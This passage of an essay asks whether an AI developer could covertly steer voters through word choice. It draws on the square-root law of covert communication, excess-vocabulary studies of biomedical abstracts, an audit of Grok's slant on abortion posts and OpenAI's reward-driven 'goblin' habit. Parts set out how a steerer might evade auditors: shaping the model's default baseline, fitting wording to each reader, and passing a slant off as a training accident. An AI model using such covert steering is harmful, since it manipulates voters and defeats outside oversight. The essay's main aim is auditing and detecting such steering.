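*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for one kind of radio signal. If the receiver and the observer have equally noisy equipment, and the observer's detection rate may exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 15,000 symbols for the 25-bit library instruction. An instruction twice as long needs about 60,000.

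*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three real methods of hiding messages in digital images against four detection methods, and the results followed the law closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for material in which each symbol depends on the one before, which is a little closer to language.

### What the law assumes

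The most important assumption is that the observer knows what normal material looks like. Another is that the receiver shares a secret with the sender, which a steerer's readers don't. But an observer who counts words gets the same counts whether the altered words carry a message or a slant, so the limit on alterations still matters for steering.

Theorists disagree about how widely the law applies. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", because in some models the hidden message can grow in proportion to the text. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves it for discrete symbols, provided no mixture of the non-silent symbols looks exactly like silence to the observer. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) lists further exceptions, starting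 with an observer who is unsure of the channel's statistics. Such an observer has to accept a range of patterns as normal, and a hidden signal may fall within that range.

Ahmadi and colleagues mention that the limit may not hold if the sender can choose or shape the "default behavior" with which the observer compares the signal. This exception suits AI developers particularly well because they decide how their assistants normally write. If an assistant has preferred "shut" from the start, nobody has an unaltered version to compare it with, although an auditor can still compare it with human writing or other companies' models.

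A sender can also escape the law by knowing the exact statistics of ordinary material. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review, explains that such a sender can generate messages that follow those statistics perfectly. Nobody knows the exact statistics of photographs, but a developer can calculate how likely its own model is to choose each word. The developer might therefore be able to hide a great deal from an auditor that a receiver with the key could read.

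That would do little for a steerer whose readers don't have the key. If the texts as a whole have exactly their usual word frequencies, those readers will on average react as they always do. To move the average reader with a single slant for everyone, the steerer has to change the frequencies, which an auditor can count.

### Large numbers help the auditor too

A bias of 0.1 percentage points can decide an evenly split election because random variation in individual votes averages out over ten million voters. Random variation in word choice also averages out over ten million texts, which makes a bias in wording easier to detect.

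Suppose each of 10 million voters reads one answer containing one of two words that normally appear equally often, and that reading the steerer's preferred word makes a voter 1 percentage point more likely to vote for party A. An effect that large is a generous assumption, given the results for "be a voter". To gain 10,000 votes, the steerer needs a million extra uses of its word, which means raising the word's frequency from 50% to 60%. An auditor who knows the normal frequency would have a good chance of detecting that change with only about 200 answers.

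The steerer could keep the slant no larger than chance variation, so that even someone who read all ten million texts would have trouble finding it. That allows about 1,600 extra uses, which gain about 16 votes. If each voter reads 100 such choices, and their effects add up without fading, the gain is about 160 votes. Neither gain is likely to change the result, because chance variation in the vote is about 1,600. A larger electorate doesn't help, since the hidden slant and the chance variation in the vote both grow with the square root of the number of voters.

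The data-processing inequality makes this argument more general. The steerer's decision to favour party A affects the votes only through the texts, so the votes can't contain more information about that decision than the texts do. If the steering is strong enough to determine who wins, a complete record of the texts must contain strong evidence of it.

Real auditors seldom have a complete record, and they may not know what to look for. They also have to allow for changes in language unrelated to steering.

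### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Researchers have found a shift in vocabulary in one large corpus without knowing in advance which words to count. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used to estimate excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024, the researchers projected each word's frequency forward from 2021 and 2022 and compared the projection with its actual frequency in 2024.

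"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential", a much more common word, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. A total of 454 words showed a marked excess in 2024, compared with 190 at the pandemic's peak in 2021. Nearly all the pandemic words were about the subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while nearly all the 2024 words were stylistic. This study therefore closely resembles an audit of lexical steering.

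Kobak and colleagues estimated how many abstracts AI had processed by counting those that contained at least one word from a chosen set. Ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave a minimum of 13.4%. A separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the particular words chosen.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) refined the estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% expected from earlier trends. Even if AI had put "these" into every abstract it helped write, it could have added the word only to the 67% that would otherwise have lacked it. AI must therefore have helped write at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts. With larger sets of words and the full text of papers, the estimate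 for that month rose to 89%.

The method has a limit that more data would not remove. With over a million abstracts a year, chance moves even a common word's frequency by only about 0.05 percentage points. But Kobak and colleagues counted a common word as excess only if its frequency exceeded the expected level by more than 1 point. They chose that threshold so that most words would stay well below it in ordinary years. A steerer's slant of 0.1 points might be far too large to be chance yet still look like an ordinary change in usage. Shared trends therefore cause auditors the same trouble that scandals and recessions cause steerers.

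### The audit of Grok on X

An auditor who can question an AI system directly can avoid most of this trouble by changing one thing at a time. Tsirtsis and colleagues did so with "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to give background on posts. They chose 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, all by different users. Using X's published instructions for the feature, they asked Grok to explain each post five times. Each explanation contained three claims, and another AI model classified the resulting 1,170 claims by stance.

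When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most agreed with it and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

To find the cause, they removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Including the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" added about 20 points to the difference (11 to 28). Without it, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

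The slant was in which claims Grok made, so this was not lexical steering, but an auditor could use the same procedure to compare synonyms. With only 78 posts, the researchers found the slant, measured it and traced it to one sentence in Grok's instructions. They could trace it because X had published those instructions. If the slant had come from Grok's training, the same test could have revealed it, but there would have been no sentence to remove.

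### A visible shift and a hidden purpose

Finding a slant doesn't reveal why it is there. The guideline in X's instructions applies to posts on every subject, and the audit can't show whether whoever wrote it wanted a pro-life slant, foresaw it without minding, or never thought about abortion.

Kobak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method detects unexpected changes in vocabulary but "cannot separate different causes". If someone had deliberately promoted a few of the 454 words, the method could not have distinguished them from the rest.

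A shift in a model's vocabulary usually has an innocent cause. OpenAI measured the rise of "goblin" in November 2025, after a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of the model's verbal habits. The increase didn't seem alarming. Only months later, after another increase, did OpenAI compare answers produced during training and trace the habit to a training reward.

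Outsiders could have counted the mentions of goblins, but they could not have found that reward, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records. A company that had slanted its model on purpose could offer an equally plausible story about training, and outsiders would have no way to check it. The best reply to the argument from auditing is that a steerer may not need to hide a shift in vocabulary if it can pass the shift off as an accident.

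A developer can still correct a slant without determining who was at fault. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but by then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words even more than the model before it. A slant timed for an election could likewise affect the vote before anyone removed it.

Someone also has to look for these shifts to detect them. Tsirtsis and colleagues think European Union law leaves a gap here, since it is unclear whether the AI Act requires developers to test whether their models push opinionated texts in one direction. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers some access to the largest platforms' data to study systemic risks, which might help outside auditors.

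### Moving baselines

As people pick up words from AI systems, human writing becomes a less reliable baseline. Kobak and colleagues' method can't distinguish an abstract that AI edited from one whose author has started to write like AI. Holzwarth and colleagues say that projecting human usage forward from before ChatGPT becomes "more tenuous" every year. People can also move the baseline the other way by avoiding words they associate with AI, as may have happened with "delve". Both teams expect these changes to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing.

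A patient steerer might benefit from this. If a word spreads over ten years, and half of its uses eventually come from people who didn't use an AI system that day, an auditor can't easily tell how much of the word's rise the system caused. It has also become harder to tell which system is responsible. Yakura and colleagues describe the first 18 months of ChatGPT as a "rare window of measurement", because millions of people were using a single model with an unusually distinctive vocabulary.

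Moving baselines are less of a problem for direct tests. An auditor who has kept a model's old answers can ask the new version the same questions, and changes in how people write don't affect that comparison.

### Wording that differs between readers

If an assistant writes "shut" to half the town and "close" to the other half, both words may be as common as before, and an auditor who has only the overall counts would find nothing. Wording fitted to each reader can therefore go undetected by the kind of test Kobak and colleagues used, and the argument about average readers doesn't apply to it.

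Sending particular words to particular people still leaves a pattern that an auditor can look for if they know who received which text. OpenAI found its first clue to the goblins in a similar way, by separating the answers of users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality from the rest. An outside auditor could create accounts with different histories, ask the same questions from each and compare the answers.

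This works well for large groups, but less well if the assistant fits its words to one person's memories, because the auditor's invented accounts won't have those memories. The auditor then needs that person's own conversations, which the steerer already has, and would have to get them from her or from the company that runs the assistant. About 200 instances of the same word choice would be enough to reveal a shift from 50% to 60%.
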